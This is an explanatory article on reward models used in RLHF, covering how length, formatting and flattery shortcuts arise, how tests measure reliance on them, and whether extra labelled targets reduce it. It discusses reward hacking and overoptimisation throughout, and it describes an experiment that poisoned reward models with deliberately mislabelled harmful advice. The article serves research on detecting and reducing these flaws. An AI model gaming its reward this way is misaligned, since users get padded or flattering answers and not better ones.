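# Training reward models with extra labelled targets to reduce reliance on shortcuts

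## Reward models, shortcuts and extra labelled targets

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and scores how good the answer is. Developers train it on judgements from people or other models, then use its scores to improve a language model. Suppose somebody asks in what year the Berlin Wall fell. One answer is "1989". The other opens with a compliment on the question, spends three paragraphs on the Cold War and ends with "towards the end of the 1980s". If a reward model scores the first answer 0.7 and the second 1.2, it has made a fairly common kind of mistake. Researchers have tried to make such mistakes rarer by collecting other labels in addition to which answer someone preferred. Many papers have been written on this approach, but how well it works and whether it justifies the expense are not well settled.

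### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models have two parts. The backbone is a large pretrained transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and it turns the prompt and answer into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The head is a small layer that turns the vector into a score. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the head usually reads the vector at the final token, the last piece of the text. With $h(x,y)$ for the vector of prompt $x$ and answer $y$, a linear head computes

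$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, calls this a scalar reward model, as opposed to a generative one, which writes out a critique in words.

The training data are prompts with two answers each and a label for the answer that a rater preferred. Raters find comparisons easier than marks. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and still know which of two answers is more accurate. To get from scores to preferences, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

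$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log P$, averaged over the pairs. In the Berlin Wall case the gap between the scores is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the long answer is 62%. If the rater picked it, the loss is 0.47. If the rater picked "1989", the loss is 0.97, and training raises the score of "1989" relative to that of the long answer.

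Only the difference counts: scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would give the same 62%. The form of the push matters more for what follows. One training step moves the head's weights $w$ in proportion to

$$(1-P)\,\big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big),$$

which means that every property in which the two vectors differ gets a share of the credit for the win, whether or not the rater paid any attention to it.

### What optimisation does to a small error

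Developers use the trained reward model's score in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model (called the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, which requires no further training.

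Both procedures search for high scores, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. In the mildest case, the score is true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed. If the error has a quarter of the variance of the quality, four fifths of any gain in score is real improvement and one fifth comes from selecting answers with favourable errors. Some of the optimisation is therefore wasted, but under these assumptions more of it never makes the answers worse.

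Optimising too far against a trained reward model can make outputs worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised against the smaller models. The smaller models' score (the proxy score) kept rising, while the large model's score (the gold score) rose and then fell. For best-of-n, they fitted the gold score with $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The fitted score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls with further optimisation.

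They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the training data, and give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model can keep favouring length beyond the point where it helps, and optimisation then pushes the policy towards those lengths. Reward hacking is the term for a policy earning high scores through flaws in the reward model.

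More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law in which the best attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. If the law holds, going from the smallest to the largest of these datasets raises the best attainable gain by a factor of about 1.4. For their smallest reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit the data almost equally well, but the returns are poor on either curve. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a different kind of label would help more than additional comparisons.

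### Shortcuts, and how pairs teach them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons using images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. The training images gave the network no way to determine that shape was the intended rule. A test set from the same source could not have exposed the problem either, because doing so requires out-of-distribution data, meaning test data from a different source than the training data.

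For a reward model, a shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right label in the training data but does not itself make an answer good. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) explicitly treat reward hacking as a case of shortcut learning.

Length is the best-studied shortcut. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, scored 4,000 answers with them and found that longer answers tended to score higher. When they ran PPO against such a model, the average answer from a policy built on Alpaca, an early open chatbot, grew by a third, from 513 to 689 in their units. The Alpaca reward model had the weakest rank correlation between score and length of the three for which they give figures (0.18, against 0.26 for LLaMA and 0.39 for BLOOMZ), yet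 its policy's answers lengthened most. The BLOOMZ policy's average answer barely grew, from 502 to 513. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a weak correlation on a fixed set of answers evidently does not guarantee a small effect after optimisation.

Their remedy used no extra labels. They trained a second, much smaller network alongside the main one and discarded it afterwards. They added noise to its input so that it could learn little except crude patterns such as length. The Alpaca policy's answers then grew to a length of 586 instead of 689, and human annotators preferred them to those of ordinary PPO, with a win rate of 57%. Any scheme that pays for extra labels has to outperform simple label-free methods like this one.

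Shen and colleagues suspect that raters simply lean towards longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how far the data lean, and the answer is not very far:

| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Correlation of score with length after training |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labels) | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack (upvotes) | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (synthetic labels) | 63.1% | 0.67 |

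The dataset with the slightest bias towards longer answers produced the strongest correlation between length and score. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training. On most pairs the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the model had learned almost nothing from them. Where the gap was large, the model was mostly relying on length, including in the pairs it got confidently wrong. My guess is that this happens because length favours the same kind of answer across many pairs, while the other reasons for preferring an answer keep changing.

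On WebGPT, PPO lengthened the policy's answers from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in score remained when Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length. A reward that measured only length won 56% of simulated comparisons, almost as many as the learned reward model's 58%. Balancing the data by length did not reliably solve the problem. On WebGPT it removed the correlation between length and reward but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

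Other shortcuts recur across the literature:

- **Formatting.** *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of paragraphs as a bias in its own right, next to length.
- **Agreeable tone.** In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a sycophantic opening added at random to 30% of answers cost a standard reward model 11.4 points of accuracy.
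- **Confident style.** Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put an admission of uncertainty in front of correct answers, and the accuracy of five reward models fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues also found that several newer reward models, whose makers had curated the data to discourage verbosity, penalise long correct answers. Shortcuts also overlap, so discouraging one can increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty during reinforcement learning. The answers got shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

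### What one label leaves out

A rater who compares two answers weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the reward model receives only a single label. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives this as the reason a model struggles to work out which quality decided the label. If the winning answer is correct, longer than its rival and set out in bullet points, then "correct wins", "longer wins" and "bullet points win" all explain the label equally well. A whole dataset rules out some of these explanations, but Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, and that a larger sample does not by itself identify the right one.

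The hypothesis is that further labels would supply the missing reason why one answer won. An extra target is any label that a reward model learns to predict besides which answer won, and there are four main kinds. Attribute ratings are scores for one named quality at a time, such as correctness or verbosity. Written reasons, which papers also call rationales, justifications or critiques, are explanations of why one answer is better. Step labels are judgments of the individual steps of a solution, separate from its final answer. Shortcut labels mark the unwanted feature so that training can make the score depend less on it.

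Some features are much harder to label than others. A computer can easily count words, but detecting flattery requires a judge, and Ye and colleagues note that labels for such features are often hard to get.

A result from outside language models gives some grounds for caution, because the gain from an extra target depends heavily on the baseline. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added reasons to the preference loss when training agents, and three annotators then compared the agents' behaviour blind. In one setting, adding reasons raised the annotators' preference rate from 33% to 65%. But preference training with a regularisation term, a mathematical restraint on the learned reward, reached 68%, and the full method reached 67%.

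### Representing a feature and using it

Suppose a developer adds a second head, $v \cdot h(x,y)$, and trains it to predict correctness ratings. If it predicts them well on new answers, the backbone represents correctness. But the score still comes from the first head, where $w$ may give that information little weight, so the score may still depend on length. If a paper reports only accurate attribute predictions, its results show that the model represents a good feature but don't show whether the final score uses it.

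Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model gave the right option the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the five models scored the suggested option above the right one in 24% to 63% of cases. Models that could identify the right answer without the suggestion had often stopped scoring by it. This does not prove that correctness could still be read from the vector, because the suggestion changes the vector too.

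Intervention makes it easier to establish whether a reward model's head uses a feature. Fein and colleagues studied an older reward model that strongly favoured long answers. They found the direction in the head's input vector that separates wordy answers from concise ones and subtracted it before the head computed the score. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so the head had been relying on that direction.

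## Measuring how far a reward model relies on a shortcut

Subtracting a direction from the head's input, as Fein and colleagues did, requires access to the model's weights. Four simpler tests need only the model's scores. A developer can split test pairs by which answer the shortcut favours, rewrite answers so that only the shortcut changes, correlate scores with length, or optimise against the reward model and check whether the answers really improve. To find out whether extra labels helped, the developer trains two reward models in the same way, except that only one uses the labels, and runs the same test on both with the same items.

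### Splitting test pairs by the shortcut

This test uses pairs of answers for which the developer knows the better one. The developer splits the pairs by whether the better answer is longer or shorter, then computes the reward model's accuracy in each group. A model that always preferred the longer answer would get every pair right in the first group and every pair wrong in the second, so the gap between the two accuracies indicates how much the model relies on length. The same split works for bullet points or flattery if someone can detect them.

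Suppose model A is the baseline, and B and C are two attempts to improve it with extra labels:

| Model | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Gap | Accuracy if half the pairs favour length | Accuracy if 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 70% | 79% |
| B | 92% | 62% | 30 points | 77% | 86% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 75% | 78% |

B beats A in both groups, but its gap is the same 30 points, so it is a better reward model that relies on length about as much as A does. C loses five points where length helps and gains fifteen where length misleads, so it relies on length less. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. On a test set where the longer answer wins 80% of the time, C has the lowest overall accuracy of the three.

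With 200 pairs in each group, the 95% margin of error on A's gap is about 8.5 points, so a fall from 30 to 25 could easily be chance. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, which limits the gap for accurate models. For example, B's gap is smaller than A's in percentage points but larger in log-odds (1.95 against 1.53). The pairs with a shorter correct answer may also be harder, and if they are, even a model unaffected by length would show a gap. Comparing two models on the same pairs is therefore safer than interpreting one model's gap alone.

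The best-known public test set, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), covers only half of the split. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues chose preferred answers that were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, so that a model could not score well by favouring longer answers. This makes RewardBench a reasonable check on accuracy when length doesn't help. But a score of 62% there could come from B, which has a gap of 30 points, or from a model that scores 62% on everything.

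Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 319 come from adversarial sets designed to fool language models acting as judges. In most of these, the rejected answer is well written but responds to a slightly different request. The reward model Starling-RM-34B got 91% of the ordinary comparisons from the same source right, but only 31% of the pairs in which the rejected answer was written for a similar prompt, where guessing would have given 50%. The polished style of the rejected answers evidently misled it, although the pairs do not isolate which aspect of the style was responsible.

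*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures a reward model's accuracy separately for cases where preferring elaborate style would help and cases where it would hurt. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. Both answers usually come from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a reward model cannot pick the right one by recognising a stronger model's style. Each answer has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, Easy accuracy the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and Hard accuracy the three in which the wrong answer does.

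Easy minus Hard is the gap from the worked example, and here the questions in the two groups are the same. Two leading models had nearly identical averages but very different gaps:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 24.9 |
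| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% | −11.9 |

The Skywork model did worse than chance when style favoured the wrong answer, and its Hard accuracy on maths was 28.4%. SOLAR has a negative gap, which means it did better when the right answer was the plainer one. A model can rely on a shortcut in either direction, so a method that moves the gap from 30 to −12 has overcorrected.

### Changing only the shortcut

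A more direct test is to edit an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into a version $y'$ that differs only in the shortcut, then average the change in score, $r(x,y') - r(x,y)$, over a few hundred prompts. A second measure is how often the edit changes which of two answers scores higher.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows why it helps to make a second edit, one that changes the quality. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding seven words of padding about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66. One example proves little, but the ratio of the two effects is more informative than either number alone.

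Training may change the scale of a reward model's scores, so a raw change in score can mislead when the developer compares models before and after training. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found that fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 pairs shrank the spread of its scores by a factor of three to six, even when the pairs taught only a preference for politer answers. An edit that used to add 1.2 to the score might then add 0.3 with no real fall in reliance. Dividing the change in score by the standard deviation of the model's scores over a fixed set of answers removes most of this problem.

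It is also hard to change only one attribute of an answer. Puri and Prakash built their politeness pairs so that both answers gave sound medical advice, but found on inspection that the politer answers were also vaguer and left out likely causes that the other answers named. RM-Bench has a similar limitation. Removing Markdown changes little besides the formatting, but Liu and colleagues made the concise versions by having GPT-4o summarise the detailed ones, so the concise versions contain less information as well as fewer words.

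Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran the rewriting test on a large scale in *reWordBench*, applying 28 transformations to RewardBench items and measuring the drop in accuracy. Some transformations use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks around the text. Others imitate natural variation with paraphrases, typing errors or translation into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects, such as by renaming the variables in a program. Most transformations change both answers in the same way, so a good reward model should still prefer the same one.

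The transformation most relevant to shortcuts swaps two answer formats in RewardBench's maths items. In the original items, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a model could do very well without checking any maths. When Wu and colleagues made the swap, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The model was presumably doing some maths, since it stayed well above chance, but a good part of its original score had depended on the format.

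Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, and accuracy fell by similar amounts in large and small models. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. Some of these drops may be legitimate, because Wu and colleagues do not guarantee that a machine-written paraphrase keeps the meaning. They also point out that robustness is worthless by itself. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly robust to edits, so the results of a rewriting test should always be reported with the model's accuracy.

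### Correlating the score with length and other features

Correlation is the easiest of the four tests to run, since it needs neither labels nor rewritten answers. The evaluator scores a few thousand answers, counts their tokens and computes the correlation between score and token count, preferably among answers to the same prompt, because prompts that call for long answers can otherwise distort the result.

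Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, measured the correlation between reward scores and response length on the Hard part of RM-Bench. It was 0.488 for a standard reward model and 0.123 for a model they trained to use fewer features. The standard model's accuracy was 76.4% on Easy and 33.6% on Hard, which is also consistent with reliance on length.

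The ideal correlation between score and length depends on the test data and is not always zero. Thorough answers are often both longer and better, in which case a perfect judge's scores would rise with length. In the Hard part of RM-Bench, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style and is usually longer, so a perfect judge's scores should fall with length within each prompt. Duan and colleagues' 0.123 is a clear improvement on 0.488 but may still be too high. A low correlation is not a guarantee either, as Shen and colleagues' Alpaca model showed.

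To measure several features at once, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, replace the correlation with a regression. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text in Anthropic's set of 160,800 comparisons for 19 features. Two were wanted, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which they call spoiler features, included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

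where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two texts in pair $i$ have in common. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues compared a small open reward model before and after its makers trained it on Anthropic's comparisons. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two versions' scores cover ranges of similar width, so the comparison is fair. Training made the model respond much more to a wanted feature and somewhat less to an unwanted one, which is the pattern a developer would hope to get from extra labels.

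A regression cannot show that eloquence itself raises the score, because eloquence may be correlated with features missing from the list. Revel and colleagues therefore had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone, and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds that the model switched to the wrong answer rose by 13%. Eloquence had an imprint of 0.81, but changing it had no significant effect, either because the imprint partly reflected something else or because some 1,600 pairs were too few to detect the effect.

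Revel and colleagues report that some feature labels change when a different language model does the labelling. The human preferences are noisy too. On pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs that it got right both times. Some of the apparent errors are probably mislabelled pairs, which would also distort the accuracies in a split test.

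### Optimising against the reward model

The remaining test reproduces the failure that matters in practice, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. The developer draws many answers per prompt from the policy and scores each one with both the reward model under test (the proxy) and a stronger judge (the gold model). For n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the developer keeps the answer with the highest proxy score among n and averages the gold scores of the answers kept. The failure has begun if the gold score falls while the proxy score continues to rise. Useful figures to report are the n at which the gold score peaks and how far it has dropped by the largest n. The developer can reuse the same answers for every reward model, so comparing models with and without extra labels takes little more work than testing one.

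To compare different amounts of optimisation, researchers convert n into a KL divergence from the original policy. Rank all the answers that the policy could give by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws has density $nu^{n-1}$ at position $u$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

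provided that no two answers tie. For n = 16 this is about 1.8, for n = 64 about 3.2, and for n = 405 about 5. Reaching a divergence of 10 would take roughly 60,000 draws per prompt, so best-of-n is practical only for fairly small distances.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy further from its starting point than best-of-n can, but KL divergfences are not comparable between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, although the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. They also found that larger and smaller policies over-optimised by about the same amount, so a test with a small policy is probably informative about a larger one.

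The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests optimising to a divergence of about $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt. Stopping earlier misses some improvement, and going further risks over-optimisation. With 10,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1%, the divergence is 4.6, or roughly best-of-270. Nobody has a precise value for $p$, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how slowly the suggested divergence grows with more data. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 2.3. A best-of-n test that stops at n = 16 may end well before the gold score starts to fall.

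Tests that need less compute cannot replace optimising a policy against the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. A reward model could likewise pass every length test and still fail once a policy is optimised against it.

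### How far to trust the gold score

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues, the gold model also labelled the proxy's training pairs, so it is right by definition. This suits a study of how over-optimisation grows, but it is a serious limitation for a study of shortcuts, because the test can't detect any shortcut that the two models share. If the gold model rewards length, a proxy that also rewards it looks accurate, and extra labels that removed this bias from the proxy would lower its gold score.

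This worry is realistic, since even Nemotron-340B-Reward, a very large reward model, got only 56% of the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench right. Gold models also have to score the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces, and reWordBench shows that an unfamiliar form easily causes errors even in models with 70 billion parameters. The risk is probably greatest when the gold model and the extra labels come from the same family of language models, because the proxy then learns the gold model's preferences directly.

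For maths and code, a developer can avoid the problem by checking final answers or running the programs. For open-ended answers, people have to judge at least a sample. Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train a policy and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of the original model. The trained policy won 50% of the comparisons and lost 22%. Two human experts then judged 50 of the pairs blind. On average they also favoured the trained policy, but by a smaller margin, with 51% wins and 31% losses. One expert called 6% of the pairs ties, while the other called 30%. A sample of 50 pairs is enough to show that a gold model is badly wrong, but too small to settle a difference of a few percentage points.

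### Why a benchmark average is not enough

Because optimisation tests are expensive, many developers would rather look up a benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for doing so. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In most domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. In the ties domain, several answers are equally right, as with "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well there if the differences between its scores for right answers are small compared with the gap between right and wrong answers. Ties is the domain closest to a shortcut test, because a wide spread in scores among equally right answers must come from something other than correctness.

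RewardBench 2 mostly measures general accuracy, but here it is used to predict the results of the optimisation test. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as maths and coding, and found a strong correlation (0.87) between benchmark scores and task results. Best-of-16 is mild optimisation, though, and the benchmark predicted results with PPO much less well. Across 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. High-scoring reward models built from a different starting model than the policy often failed to improve the policy at all.

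Results for the older benchmarks are even weaker. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, RewardBench score correlates negatively with performance after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested only four reward models and found a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. Among these four, higher Hard accuracy on chat was associated with policies that depended less on style.

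Puri and Prakash's October 2026 experiment shows that an average can hide large failures. They fine-tuned two strong open reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which they had labelled the harmful answer as better. The harmful and sound answers were similar in length and in how cautiously they were worded. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs, written by a different language model and covering eight areas, from law to home repairs. The original models never preferred the harmful answer, while the fine-tuned ones preferred it in 88% to 96% of pairs.

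Yet on RewardBench 2, the fine-tuned versions of the Llama-based model fell only from 83.8 to 79.0 and 78.5, and both still outscored the other original model, which had 77.9. Their safety scores fell further, by 6.6 and 11.0 points, but not by enough to suggest a reversed preference. Fine-tuning on the politeness pairs led to a harmful preference in only 9.5% of the test pairs, so the content of the labels was mostly responsible, not fine-tuning itself.

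Puri and Prakash planted this preference deliberately, whereas a shortcut usually comes from ordinary data. The preference also did not extend to harmful answers in general. On pairs built around broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the two Llama-based versions chose the harmful answer 17% and 37% of the time. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against the altered models, so the harm to a trained policy is unknown. The practical lesson for anyone adding labels is to test with pairs that target the suspected preference, since 799 such pairs exposed a reversal that lowered the score on a general benchmark by only about five points.

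## How an extra training target can change what the model relies on

If a split test shows that a reward model relies on length, the developer might also train it to predict correctness ratings. This may reduce the model's reliance on length even though the added training doesn't target length directly. The usual explanation is that the ratings improve the backbone's representation of correctness, which gives the preference head a better feature than length to use.

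### How the extra loss reaches the score

The standard recipe, which Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025), in *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, set out for any number of extra tasks, simply adds the losses:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{extra}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{preference}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and the developer chooses the weight $\lambda$. Let a second head $v \cdot h$ predict a correctness rating $a$, with squared error as its loss. Both losses then send gradients into the backbone, which change the vector $h$ of each answer. For the preferred answer of a pair, the two pushes on $h$ are

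$$(1-P)\,w \quad\text{from the preference loss,}\qquad 2\lambda\,(a - v\cdot h)\,v \quad\text{from the extra loss.}$$

The preference loss pushes the vector only along $w$, the direction that the score already depends on. If $w$ mostly measures length early in training, the backbone mostly learns to represent length more clearly. The extra loss pushes the vector along $v$ to match the correctness ratings, so correct and incorrect answers differ more clearly along $v$ as training continues. The preference head learns to use whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones, so it then relies more on correctness. This leaves less error for length to reduce, although nothing forces the head to stop using length.

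Developers sometimes freeze the backbone to save computation. Training then leaves the vectors unchanged, and the two heads share no trainable parameters, so the preference head ends up exactly as it would have without the ratings. The ratings can then affect the score only if the developer computes it from the second head's predictions.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared frozen and trainable backbones in a reward model with 2 billion parameters. Their extra target needed no new labels. They kept the head that the original language model used for writing text, and trained it to produce the preferred answer while the reward head learned the preferences. These are the accuracies after training on 400,000 pairs:

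| Training | Pairs from the same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Trainable backbone | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Trainable backbone and extra target | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The last two columns are out-of-distribution tests. On pairs from the training source, the frozen model reached 63.9% with 40,000 training pairs and did not improve with more, probably because its fixed features limited it. The extra target added 1.1 points on pairs from the training source and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. We would expect a larger gain out of distribution if the model relied less on shortcuts, but these results do not break down accuracy by length or any other shortcut. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the writing task helping to preserve the pretrained features, which a new, randomly initialised reward head distorts.

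In *Tell me why!*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested the mechanism more directly, though not in language models. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to pick the odd one out of several objects in a simulated room. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could earn the reward by relying on any of the three. Some agents also learned to predict generated sentences about just one of these properties. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture. Agents trained without the sentences tended to choose by colour, the easiest property, whereas those trained with them chose by the property in their sentences more than 85% of the time.

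The agents did not need the sentences during the test. Supplying sentences as an input instead of a target did not help, and neither did sentences chosen at random, regardless of the objects in the room. This is good evidence that an extra target can determine which of several equally predictive features a network uses. The conditions were favourable, though, because a program generated the sentences and could label every episode without error, whereas human raters make mistakes. The method worked for colour as well as for texture. An extra target can strengthen whatever property it describes, so training a shared backbone to predict verbosity ratings could make length easier for the preference head to use.

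### A worked example with quality and length

A small calculation shows how much a better feature can help. Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer and $\ell$ its length, both scaled to variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. If both are normally distributed, the longer of two answers is the better one about 70% of the time, a stronger link than in the datasets Singhal and colleagues studied. The reward model measures length exactly but has only a noisy reading of quality, $s = q + e$, where the error $e$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of everything else.

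Suppose first that raters judge quality alone. The best linear prediction of $q$ has the form $a s + b \ell$, and its errors must be uncorrelated with both $s$ and $\ell$. This gives two equations:

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,a + 0.6\,b = 1, \qquad 0.6\,a + b = 0.6.$$

The second equation gives $b = 0.6(1-a)$, and substituting this into the first gives

$$a = \frac{0.64}{0.64+\sigma^2}, \qquad b = \frac{0.6\,\sigma^2}{0.64+\sigma^2}.$$

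When the noise in the quality reading has a variance of 1, the model puts a weight of 0.39 on that reading and 0.37 on length. If an extra target cuts the variance to 0.25, the weights become 0.72 and 0.17.

Now suppose that the raters like long answers for their own sake, so that their scores equal $q + 0.5\,\ell$. The best prediction of those scores has the same weight on the quality reading as before, but 0.5 more on length. The table gives both cases, along with the two accuracies of the split test, calculated against true quality for normally distributed variables:

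| What raters reward | Noise variance | Weight on quality reading | Weight on length | Accuracy, better answer longer | Accuracy, better answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 90% | 51% |
| Quality | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 92% | 72% |
| Quality | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Quality and length | 1 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 95% | 34% |
| Quality and length | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 97% | 52% |
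| Quality and length | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 68% |

(The Bradley-Terry loss would rescale both weights by the same factor, which leaves the accuracies unchanged.)

A better quality feature reduces the reliance on length. When raters judge quality alone, the gap between the two accuracies falls from 39 points to 20, and almost all of the improvement comes from pairs in which the better answer is shorter. But some reliance remains until the model measures quality without error. Padding an answer by one standard deviation of length still adds 0.17 to its score, and a policy under enough optimisation pressure will learn to exploit this. Relying on length is justified on the training data, because length carries information about quality when the model's measure of quality is noisy. But the policy can lengthen answers without improving them, and the correlation then disappears.

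A better quality feature also can't correct for labels that reward length. If raters reward length directly, the weight on length stays above 0.5 as long as the quality feature has any noise, and even a perfect measure of quality leaves a gap of 32 points. The only remedies are to change the labels or how training uses them. Correctness ratings that also favour long answers would make things worse, because the "quality" feature they improve would then partly measure length.

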